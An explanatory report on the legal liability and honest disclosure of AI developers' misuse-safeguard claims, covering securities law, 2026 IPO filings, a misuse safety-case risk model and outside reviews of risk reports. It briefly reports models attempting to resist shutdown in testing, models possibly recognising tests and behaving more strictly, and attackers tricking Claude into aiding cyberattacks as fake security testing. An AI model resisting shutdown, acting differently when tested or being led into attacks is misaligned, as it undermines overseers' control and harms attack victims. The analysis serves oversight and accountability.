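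Any final bill could override only state rules on how companies build and test models, leaving states free to punish false statements. Alternatively, it could override every state law written specifically for AI, which would probably end SB 53's bans but might leave general consumer protection laws in place. If those laws survived, a state could still sue over a misleading safeguard claim in an advertisement, but it might have no good way to punish the same claim in a private letter to its own officials.

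## What companies tell investors about their safeguards

Investors can sue for themselves, whereas only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53 and only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act. A shareholder who lost money because a company misdescribed its safeguards can bring a federal case on behalf of everyone who bought shares in the same period. Settlements can reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

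Two companies that develop leading AI models sold shares to the public for the first time in 2026. SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, listed in June, and Anthropic followed in November. Before an initial public offering (IPO), a US company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Most of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the business to buyers and lists risk factors, the things that could make the shares lose value. Lawyers write these risk factors partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so they often describe a safeguard very differently than a launch post does.

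### Two routes to liability

Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud, covers misleading statements anywhere, including on a website or in an interview, if they are connected with buying or selling securities. Investors who sue must prove that the company misstated a material fact, that it meant to deceive or was reckless, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss. Recklessness means that the danger of misleading people was so obvious that the speaker must have been aware of it. Courts usually presume reliance when shares trade in an efficient market, because the price should reflect what the company has said in public.

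Since 1995, Congress has required investors suing for securities fraud to present facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness before they can demand any internal documents. The Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that intent or recklessness must be at least as convincing an explanation of those facts as any innocent one. In a case about safeguards, investors might have to get such facts from former employees, or from a system card that contradicts the launch post.

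Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers only the registration statement, but a company has very few defenses if that document contains a material misstatement. Buyers don't have to prove intent or even carelessness, and most don't have to prove reliance. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company can't. It can reduce the damages by proving that something else made the price fall.

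Suppose Corvane, the invented AI company, is going public. Its marketing staff write, without asking an engineer, that a classifier screens every answer, but answers to business customers aren't screened. If the claim appears only on the website, investors will probably lose a suit under Rule 10b-5, because carelessness doesn't count as fraud. Section 11 doesn't require a lie, so Corvane is liable under it if the claim is material and appears in the registration statement.

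A fact is material if it would significantly change the overall picture for a reasonable investor. For uncertain events, courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect. A jailbreak can therefore matter to investors even if it gives attackers little. On the public evidence, the bypass of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was minor, but the government's order in response took the product off the market for more than two weeks. "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) days after the order.

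### Silence and half-truths

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court considered when a company's silence can be fraud. Macquarie owned storage terminals for a type of fuel oil that new international shipping rules would make much less useful. It didn't discuss those rules with investors, and its shares fell about 41% when it announced that customers were renting less storage. The Court held unanimously that half-truths violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that bans misleading statements, but "pure omissions" don't, even if another rule required disclosure. It compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

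Corvane's silence about a new jailbreak is a pure omission if the company has never discussed jailbreaks in public. But if it has told investors that 500 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, leaving out the nine narrow ones it found may make that statement a half-truth. Corvane need only disclose enough to keep the statement from misleading, not everything it knows about the subject.

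Silence is riskier in a registration statement because Section 11 also covers the omission of facts that the company was "required" to state, as the Court noted in *Macquarie*. SEC rules require a company to discuss the material risks of investing in it, so Corvane could be liable for leaving a serious known bypass out of its S-1 even if the document never mentioned safeguards.

### Opinions and boasts

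Many claims about safeguards are judgments. One example is OpenAI's statement that Astra's safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, because no measurement determines how much reduction is sufficient.

The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug companies were legal. The government later sued over some of them. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion doesn't become an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. One of the Court's examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

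Suppose Corvane writes, "We believe our safeguards are among the strongest in the industry." Investors will assume that it has some basis for the comparison. If it has never looked at how rival models perform, the sentence may mislead them even if the company's managers sincerely believe it. If it did compare them carefully and one engineer disagreed with the conclusion, it probably doesn't have to disclose the disagreement, because investors expect some conflicting evidence. *Omnicare* was a Section 11 case, but federal appeals courts have applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5 too.

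Courts also dismiss many investor lawsuits because the company statements at issue are puffery, meaning promotional language too vague to rely on. "We take safety seriously" almost never supports a suit. Calling safeguards "among the strongest" is less vague now that outside groups test several companies' models under the same conditions, though "among" doesn't commit the company to a specific rank.

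### Warning of a risk that has already happened

A company can mislead investors by warning that a problem might occur when it knows one already has. In 2018, Google's lawyers told executives about a software bug that had exposed private data from hundreds of thousands of accounts on its social network, Google+, over about three years. In its next two quarterly reports, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors, which warned that such problems could occur, hadn't materially changed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled in 2021 that this could mislead investors because Alphabet knew such a problem had already occurred. Google had fixed the bug before the reports, but the court didn't think the fix removed the risk to a business that depends on users' trust. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

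The same court went further in a case against Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that it had warned of harm to its business, which the misuse hadn't yet caused. The majority held that the warning could mislead anyway, and one judge dissented on this point. The Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling but dismissed the appeal in November 2024 without deciding it. Both rulings only allowed investors to continue their suits. They carry particular weight for Anthropic and OpenAI, which are based in San Francisco.

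Suppose Corvane's registration statement contains the sentence "Our safeguards could be circumvented." Whether that warning is fair depends on whether anyone had already circumvented them by the date the statement took effect.

| What has happened by that date | Is the sentence misleading? | Rule 10b-5 claim | Section 11 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled testers have found no bypass | No | None | None |
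| A bypass yields only what weaker public models also give, and no official or customer reacts | Perhaps, but probably not in a way that matters to investors | Weak | Weak |
| A bypass yields working attack code for important software, and the executives who approve the filing know | Probably | Strong | Strong |
| The same bypass, but the report never reaches those executives | Probably | Weaker, because investors must still prove intent or recklessness | Strong |

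Few leading developers are in the position described in the first row, since the UK's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. For most of them, "could be circumvented" is already out of date when they write it. That wording does little harm if investors already know that people get around all such safeguards, but it does more harm if the company has just learned of a bypass worse than those investors know about.

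Describing the bypass in its system card helps Corvane only if the description reached investors about as clearly as the reassuring statement did. Corvane could avoid most of this problem by writing that researchers got around its safeguards in June and that others might do so again. If someone finds the first bypass a week after the registration statement takes effect, the original sentence was accurate under Section 11, but it becomes a problem if Corvane repeats it unchanged in its next quarterly report.

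In October 2024 the technology company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million after the SEC found that the company had described hacking risks as hypothetical, although it knew of two intrusions connected to the SolarWinds attack.

### SolarWinds

The SEC's case against SolarWinds is the closest precedent for a dispute over safeguards. The company sells network management software. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in its updates, which up to 18,000 customers installed.

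Since 2017, SolarWinds had published a "Security Statement" on its website describing protections that included strict passwords and limits on which employees could reach sensitive systems. The SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. The agency alleged that SolarWinds often ignored its own password rules and gave administrator rights to far too many people, and that Brown knew the statement was false.

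Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but let the fraud claim over the Security Statement continue. SolarWinds had argued that the statement was for customers. Engelmayer answered that investors could also read it on the company's public website, and that security was crucial to a company selling this kind of software. A page about misuse safeguards on an AI developer's website could matter to investors for the same reasons.

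Engelmayer treated the company's general praise of its security, in press releases, blog posts and podcasts, as puffery. The claims that survived were about practices that could be checked against internal records. An AI company's statement that "a classifier screens every answer" can be checked in the same way, while "robust safeguards" is closer to the statements he dismissed.

The judge also rejected the SEC's challenge to SolarWinds' risk factors. The company had warned in stark terms that hackers could breach its systems, and he didn't think it had to rewrite the warning after two earlier incidents in 2020 that its staff hadn't realized were connected. This ruling is more lenient than those in the Alphabet and Facebook cases, but executives in those cases knew much more clearly what had happened. An AI developer that receives a few puzzling reports of strange outputs is closer to SolarWinds,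 while one whose own staff have reproduced a jailbreak is closer to Alphabet.

The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and can't bring it again. It said the decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case. No court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent, so the 2024 ruling shows only that one judge considered such a claim strong enough to proceed. SolarWinds had settled a separate investor suit for $26 million.

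### The SEC's cases on exaggerated AI claims

Most of the agency's AI cases have involved companies that lacked the technology they advertised. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a combined $400,000. Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' spending and social media data to choose investments, but according to the SEC it had never built that ability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

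Presto Automation sold a voice system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had presented another company's technology as its own. It also found that Presto had claimed its later product eliminated human order-taking, although people had to help with most orders. Presto settled without paying a penalty. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when in fact contract workers overseas completed them by hand.

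In each case an investigator could check the claim by looking at who or what did the work. A claim that a safeguard resists expert attackers is harder to disprove, because the safeguard exists and the dispute is over how well it works, against whom and for how long. Of the four cases, Presto's is the closest to this kind of claim, since its product was real and the dispute was partly about how often it needed help. The SEC also didn't have to prove intent against Presto, because some provisions of securities law, unlike Rule 10b-5, require only negligence.

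Claims about whether a safeguard was running can be just as easy to check. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic itself disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months. Contractors are a smaller group than the public, but if Anthropic had told investors during those months that the classifiers screened every conversation, the investors could have disproved the claim from the company's records without testing any jailbreaks.

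### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 to the SEC on June 1, eight days before it released Fable 5. By the time the filing became public on October 26, the government had ordered restrictions on the model and then lifted them, so a draft that was accurate in June would have needed updating.

Anthropic updated its disclosure to investors. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters article based on an early copy of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic told investors about the export restrictions and about disabling both models for all customers. It also warned that similar actions could follow and might cause "significant reputational harm" however they ended. The disclosure presents the restrictions as something that already happened and treats only future actions as uncertain,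 as the Ninth Circuit's rulings call for.

According to Reuters, the passage listed the June order among several clashes between Anthropic and the government, including the company's dispute with the Pentagon. That fits Anthropic's view that the order was a misunderstanding. But investors need to know what prompted the order to judge how likely another one is. The risk depends mainly on politics if officials acted out of hostility toward Anthropic, but if they acted because of a reported bypass, as they said, the next jailbreak could lead to another order. The bypass was front-page news in June, so an investor would struggle to argue that Anthropic had hidden it.

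*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning about "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks". Anthropic added that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with the help of AI, but didn't identify whose AI they used. In November 2025, Anthropic had reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude in attacks on about 30 organizations, after tricking the model into treating the work as legitimate security testing. An investor who read only that sentence in the prospectus could think it was about the industry in general. Anthropic had publicized the incident itself, so an accusation of concealment would be weak, but naming Claude would have made the warning more useful.

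The prospectus is blunter about what the models can do. In it, Anthropic warns that the most capable ones could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to build chemical or biological weapons, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The company also describes behavior seen in testing, including attempts to resist shutdown. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) highlights a warning that the models could develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place. In the passage that Carpenter (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, the company writes that it "may be unable to adequately assess or mitigate the resulting risks".

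*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk factors contain 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Much of that text is unrelated to safeguards, and a longer disclosure isn't always more candid, because few investors will read all of it and they can easily miss an important fact.

Reporters treated the warnings in Anthropic's filing as extraordinary, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought they were too mild. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he concluded that Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. In his view, the filing mentions the danger to humanity only briefly and presents the company's difficulties in controlling its models as ordinary engineering problems. Both reactions are reasonable, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but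 milder than what some of Anthropic's own staff say in public.

Safeguards can also reduce a company's sales. Anthropic uses Fable's data retention to search for misuse, and Mowshowitz lists problems with that retention among the reasons the company struggled in the third quarter of 2026, noting that the filing discusses them. Investors therefore have reason to want an accurate description of the safeguards, because weak ones can lead to a shutdown and strict ones can drive customers away.

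### "Some of the strongest safeguards in the industry"

About seven weeks before the filing became public, Anthropic had described its safeguards much more positively. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy.

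This claim is probably true of misuse. Fable 5 was one of the two models that held up best in FAR.AI's test in July. The claim is also modest, because safeguards can be among the strongest in the industry even if experts can bypass them within hours, as they did with Fable 5's for single questions. It also does not contradict the warnings in the prospectus. In September Anthropic was comparing itself with competitors, while in October it was describing what could go wrong regardless of how they performed.

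But Coxon's complaint was that the companies were racing to build AI that improves itself, and good filters against hackers and bioweapon makers don't address that. A reader could easily have taken the spokesperson's reply as reassurance about that danger. The Responsible Scaling Policy was more relevant, but in February Anthropic had dropped the policy's central promise to pause development. City AM describes the policy as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards, and doesn't mention the change.

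An investor would have trouble suing over the September remark. It wasn't in the registration statement, so Section 11 doesn't apply. Under Rule 10b-5, Anthropic could call it puffery or a sincere opinion, and FAR.AI's results would give that opinion a reasonable basis. The classifier gap among contractors is evidence against the remark, but Anthropic had already made that gap public.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. According to the statement, Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the promise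 Anthropic dropped in February.

The signers don't allege in their statement that Anthropic's misuse safeguards are weak, so the statement and the September claim could both be right. "Safe" covers more than resistance to jailbreaks, and neither side defined it. "Not a safe AI company" is also an opinion, and the signers would have to defend it with evidence about Anthropic's research plans more than its filters.

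Tegmark made the accusation more specific on the day of the IPO. In a post quoted by Direct Message News, he wrote that Anthropic's leaders warn about self-improving AI in public but boast to prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage". Anthropic had written in its public S-1 that it would lose to its rivals without self-improvement, which Mowshowitz read as the core business plan. Hiding that plan from buyers of its shares would have made this a serious securities claim, but investors who read the filing knew about it. People who had heard only the public warnings may not have known.

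At the opening bell that morning, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised that the company would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe. Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would take most of the steps in its plan for slowing down only if the rest of the industry did too. Amodei's promise doesn't rule out that condition, but someone who heard only the speech would expect Anthropic to slow down alone if it had to. Under Rule 10b-5, a promise is fraudulent if the speaker doesn't mean it, but outsiders can rarely prove that.

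### SpaceX's filing and the suits so far

SpaceX's S-1 disclosed allegations "that our AI products were used to create nonconsensual explicit images" and sexualized pictures of children, and warned that these could lead to lawsuits and government action, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access*.

This is more specific than a warning that people might misuse Grok, because it identifies the kind of harm in dispute. But the word "allegations" is weak because it leaves open whether the misuse happened at all. Grok's account had posted the images in public for days, and X had announced restrictions in January to stop them. SpaceX may have chosen the word because an admission could hurt it in court, and "explicit" has a narrower legal meaning than "revealing". In its November reply to state lawsuits, however, the company's AI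 division stated as fact that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the image tool.

An investor would still find it hard to sue over that word, because newspapers had covered the images for months before the IPO and buyers had little reason to think they were only a rumor. An omission about the limits of the fix would be a better basis for a suit. If SpaceX told investors that it had restricted Grok's image tools without adding that journalists could still get such images from the separate app, it would repeat the problem with X's January announcement in a document covered by Section 11.

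Four days after SpaceX listed, the shareholder group SOC Investment Group complained in a letter to the SEC that the company's IPO filing left out important facts about xAI, including its co-founders' departure, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The letter was about disclosure of the xAI deal and was not a lawsuit over safeguards.

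By early December 2026, apparently no investor had sued an AI developer over claims about its misuse safeguards. The closest case again involves Cruise, the self-driving car company. Shareholders of its owner, General Motors, challenged statements about the driverless cars, and a federal court in Michigan let part of the suit continue, according to the law firm Cooley's review of the previous year's AI cases (2026).

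One reason for the lack of suits may be that SpaceX and Anthropic have had public shareholders only since June and November respectively, although Alphabet and Meta have had them for years. Another may be that investors need a loss to claim damages. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day. Section 11 measures damages from the price the investor paid, up to the offering price. Someone who paid $111.50 when trading opened and sold at the close therefore lost $14.33 a share but could recover none of it under that law. If the price later fell to $60 because of a material misstatement in the prospectus, buyers of those 980 million shares could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in total. Anthropic would try to prove that something else had caused the fall, such as a general drop in technology shares.

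## How to state the remaining risk honestly

An AI company could avoid many of these disputes by publishing facts it already has. At the launch of Claude Fable 5, for example, Anthropic left the details of the UK institute's single-question jailbreak to the system card. Readers who want to judge the remaining risk need such facts alongside the reassuring ones.

### What the statement should contain

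A statement about a safeguard should begin by naming the misuse and the attacker. A filter that keeps a curious teenager from getting a drug recipe may do nothing to stop a gang from writing ransomware, so readers learn very little from the claim that a model "resists misuse". Corvane, the invented AI company, might say it tested whether one person with no training in biology could get help with a biological weapon. Readers would then know that the test didn't cover professional biologists or fraud.

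The company should state how many people attacked the safeguard in its tests, for how long, with what skills and tools, and what counted as a successful attack. It should give the result with an uncertainty range, because a single figure from a small test looks more exact than it is. It should also report the number and severity of the failures it knows about, including narrow jailbreaks and those it has since blocked.

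The safeguard may not cover some products and users at all. For instance, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not cover contractors' chats until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Safeguards and attacks both change, so a company should date its statement of the remaining risk and specify the model version. It should also disclose who checked the statement, who paid them and whether the company could edit their findings.

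Finally, the company should say what would change its verdict. Corvane might promise to restrict answers about biology if anyone finds a universal jailbreak that it can't block within two days, and outsiders could later check whether it kept the promise. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or disprove. Cotra is writing about the danger of losing control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure. Companies have less excuse for vague claims about misuse, because testers can attack a safeguard and count how often they succeed.

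### The UK institute's five steps

The UK's AI Security Institute has published principles for turning a developer's general policy into a statement of this kind. It drew on its own tests of leading models and consulted developers, and it offers a template with specific questions.

The developer first turns its rules for users into requirements for its safeguards. For example, "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks". The institute suggests adding which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them. The developer then lists its safeguards in three groups: those that keep people who have access from getting harmful help, those that keep dangerous people from getting access, and those that keep the other safeguards working over time.

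In the third step, the developer collects evidence that the safeguards meet the requirements. This can include red-teaming, fixed sets of harmful prompts and automated attacks. The institute wants outsiders either to gather some of the evidence or to assess it. Next, the developer plans regular retests. It then decides whether the evidence and the plan justify saying that the safeguards are sufficient and will remain so.

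This procedure would catch many careless claims. After listing which products have a classifier, Corvane could hardly write that one screens every answer. But the institute sets no pass mark, so the developer writes its own requirement and decides whether it has met it. A company could pass easily by choosing a weak attacker.

The institute's sample requirement has the opposite problem. No safeguard can "prevent" all cyberattacks, since the institute has jailbroken every system it tested. Corvane would have to add a limit, such as the skill, money and time of the attackers it expects to stop. The principles also leave out security against model theft, although a thief could remove the safeguards.

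### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

If testers need 60 days of work to get 100 dangerous answers, an official still has to decide whether 60 days is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could work this out. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The team, which included researchers from the UK institute, wrote one for a hypothetical AI assistant.

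The developer first chooses a threshold for the harm it will accept, such as a number of expected deaths per year. It focuses on novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts only serious attempts that last more than two weeks.

Experts then write a set of harmful requests like those a novice would need to make. The developer pays red-teamers well to get answers and gives them at least the resources a novice would have. It scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). For each red-teamer, it plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting around the safeguards.

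Banning testers' accounts would keep interrupting the test, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to open new accounts after a ban. The developer then combines the testers' results into one curve and extends it beyond the end of the test.

The next step turns this curve into an estimate of risk. Let *a* be the number of serious attempts per year and *D* the expected damage if one succeeds. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long novices keep trying. The expected damage per year is

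*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral averages the chance of success over novices who give up early and those who persist. The developer calculates *R* for a world without its assistant and for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the uplift, the extra harm the assistant causes.

The developer can't observe *p*(*t*) for the protected assistant, so it adjusts the curve that experts have estimated for the unprotected one. If a novice makes *Q* requests per day and needs time *E*(*r*) to get *r* requests past the safeguards, then

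*p*(protected) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(unprotected) at time *r*/*Q*

In other words, a novice with the protected assistant reaches the same chance of success, but later.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten novices a year make a serious attempt, and a success would kill 1,000 people on average. A novice has a 2% chance of success after getting 100 answers and no chance before that. A novice who gets five answers a day from an unprotected assistant needs 20 days to reach 100. If half of the novices persist that long, the expected toll is 10 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000, or 100 deaths per year.

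The safeguards add 60 days of jailbreaking. If only 5% of novices persist for 80 days, expected deaths fall to 10 per year. If 1% would have persisted long enough to reach the same 2% chance without any AI, 2 of those deaths would have been expected anyway. The protected assistant therefore adds 8 expected deaths per year, compared with 98 for the unprotected one, and the developer checks whether 8 is below its threshold.

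The developer also has to keep checking after release, because many more people will then be looking for jailbreaks. In the example, red-teamers keep attacking the system and searching forums and black markets. If the forecast risk approaches the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices still needed time to do the work. A one-month response would have been fast enough in that simulation, though they call the one-month limit arbitrary.

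### How far to trust the estimate

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their risk model and acknowledge that some are false. They argue that a developer can compensate by choosing pessimistic values. That is easier for some assumptions than for others.

The model treats attempts as independent and their number as fixed. In practice, one person can post a jailbreak that everyone can use, and the publicity may encourage more people to try. The simulation accounts for shared jailbreaks by removing the safeguards for all users at once, but it still keeps the number of attempts fixed.

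The model also depends on the assumption that novices ask the protected assistant for the same things in the same order as they would ask an unprotected one. A real attacker might skip a blocked question, look up the answer in a library or ask another company's assistant. In that case, the delay would be shorter than 60 days. If the safeguards add only 20 days in the earlier example, and a quarter of novices persist for 40 days, the protected assistant adds 48 expected deaths per year, six times the original estimate.

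Much of the evidence in the safety case is "expert assessment". Nobody has good data on how many people a year would seriously try to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. If the estimates for the number of attempts and the damage per success could each be three times too high or too low, the expected number of deaths could be anywhere from about 1 to 72, rather than the estimated 8.

The safety case works best when an attacker needs many answers over a long period, as Anthropic expects of someone building a biological weapon. Clymer and colleagues accept that it is hard to justify when a few answers could cause great harm quickly. It would therefore have helped little in the dispute over exploit code from Fable 5, where one answer might be enough. The safety case also covers only novices, so the developer needs separate evidence that its model would not give dangerous help to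 professionals.

The safety case also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which has become harder to accept since 2025. Clymer and colleagues argued that models did not appear able to deceive testers reliably. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. If a model recognized a red-team exercise and became stricter, its safeguards would look better than they are.

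If a developer chose the worst value for every input, the estimate might be so alarming that officials would learn to ignore it. The estimate is weak evidence on its own, but the calculation is still useful because an official who doubts the 60 days can ask for the testers' logs and see how much the estimate changes with a different number.

### A slogan and two replacements

Suppose Corvane advertises, "Ask for something dangerous, and Corvane says no." The slogan has no limits on the kind of danger, the product or how hard the user tries. Corvane has tested only requests about biological weapons, so an honest version for the public might read:

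> "We train our chat app to refuse to help with biological weapons. In September 2026 we directly asked it 2,000 questions it should refuse, and it answered 4. Skilled testers then spent 600 hours trying to trick it and found 2 methods that worked on nearly every question. We have blocked both, but we expect people to find others. These results do not cover other companies' apps that use our model."

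A parent can read this in half a minute. It leaves out some failures, but it includes the most serious ones, so it doesn't give a falsely clean impression. A regulator needs more:

| Item | What Corvane reports |
|---|---|
| Misuse and attacker | Detailed help with a biological weapon for one person who has no biology training, less than $30,000 and up to three months |
| Tests | 2,000 plain requests, one try each; 20 experienced testers with 30 hours each, automated tools, unlimited retries and no bans |
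| Result for plain requests | 4 answered, or 0.2% (95% confidence interval 0.05% to 0.5%) |
| Result for skilled testers | 2 universal jailbreaks, or one per 300 hours (95% confidence interval one per 83 to one per 2,500 hours, if the rate is steady) |
| Known failures | Both universal jailbreaks, which Corvane blocked on September 20; 5 narrow ones, of which 1 still works and gives only textbook information |
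| Not covered | Business customers' apps, where no classifier screens answers; 40 contractors who use the model without filters; all other kinds of misuse |
| Date and version | Corvane 4 chat app, September 1 to 30, 2026 |
| Who checked | An outside firm, at Corvane's expense, read all the logs and reproduced both universal jailbreaks; Corvane could not edit its findings |
| What would change the verdict | Corvane will restrict biology answers if it can't block a new universal jailbreak within two days, and will retest every three months and after any change to the classifiers |

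The interval for skilled testers is wide because they found only two universal jailbreaks. Suppose testers attacked Corvane's repaired system for another 200 hours and found nothing. By the calculation used earlier for Fable 5's contest, that result would still be compatible with one universal jailbreak every 67 hours. Corvane can say that it blocked two methods, but not that the next one will be harder to find.

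A result such as "2 methods in 600 hours" doesn't teach anyone how to bypass a safeguard, although companies may object that publishing it helps attackers. The wording of a jailbreak or the exact rules that trigger a classifier would help them. The AI Security Institute suggests sharing the full justification with relevant outsiders for criticism and publishing a version of it, redacted if necessary.

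The row on what the tests don't cover is more sensitive, because attackers could use it to find unscreened apps. Corvane therefore says publicly only that the results don't apply to those apps, and gives the reason only to the regulator. Sometimes a company should close a gap before describing it. In August, Anthropic disclosed the gap affecting contractors, about four months after it had ended. But a company that discovers such a gap should immediately withdraw any claim the gap makes false, which it can do without explaining why.

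### The case for saying nothing

Corvane's lawyers might advise against publishing any of this, because an opponent could use every number in the table in court. Florida, for example, quotes OpenAI's own warnings about ChatGPT against the company. Securities law often allows a company to stay silent about a subject it has never discussed. Silence may also be good for business, because if Corvane admits to two universal jailbreaks and a competitor publishes nothing, many customers will think the competitor's product is safer.

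But the legal argument is fairly weak for a company that already advertises its safeguards. A court can find the advertising misleading whether or not the company publishes its test results, and keeping those results private may make the company look worse when they come out. A narrow, dated statement that matches the test records is much harder to challenge. It also helps a developer claim SB 53's good-faith exception if it made an honest mistake.

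The argument is stronger for a company that makes no safety claims and has no duty to disclose. Few companies that sell to schools or hospitals could avoid making safety claims, since their customers ask about safety. They are more likely to publish a thin statement that discloses only what the law requires.

Regulators could ask every large developer the same questions, so that companies gain less by staying silent. Customers who read about Corvane's two jailbreaks could then see its competitor's number too. Regulators could also treat a prompt, dated correction as a reason for leniency, so that companies have less to fear from reporting errors they find.

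But standard questions can reward poor testing. If officials and customers judge companies by how many jailbreaks their testers find, a company can improve its score by hiring worse testers. Someone outside the company therefore has to examine the tests. A recent review of Anthropic's claims about a different risk shows how much outside examination can reveal.

### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

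METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. That part covered misalignment, the danger that a model will act against its developers' intentions, rather than misuse by people. But readers faced a similar difficulty, because Anthropic had concluded that a serious risk was low and kept some of its evidence private.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

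METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal version, which contained examples the company had withheld from the public one. Those examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, but someone who read only the public version would have had too favorable a view of the monitoring.

The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating. A risk that is low because the models can't do much harm may rise with the next, more capable model, while one that is low because monitoring catches dangerous behavior may stay low for longer. The same is true of misuse, so Corvane should say whether it considers the risk low because its safeguards are strong or because its model knows little about biological weapons.

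Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they relied entirely on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept their conclusions. Still, a company with a veto can publish favorable reviews and block the others, and readers may never learn that the blocked ones exist.

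METR had much better access for two reviews, published in November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff saw internal training measurements and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

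METR was allowed to tell readers about the redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the missing evidence, but they know which conclusions to treat with more caution. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

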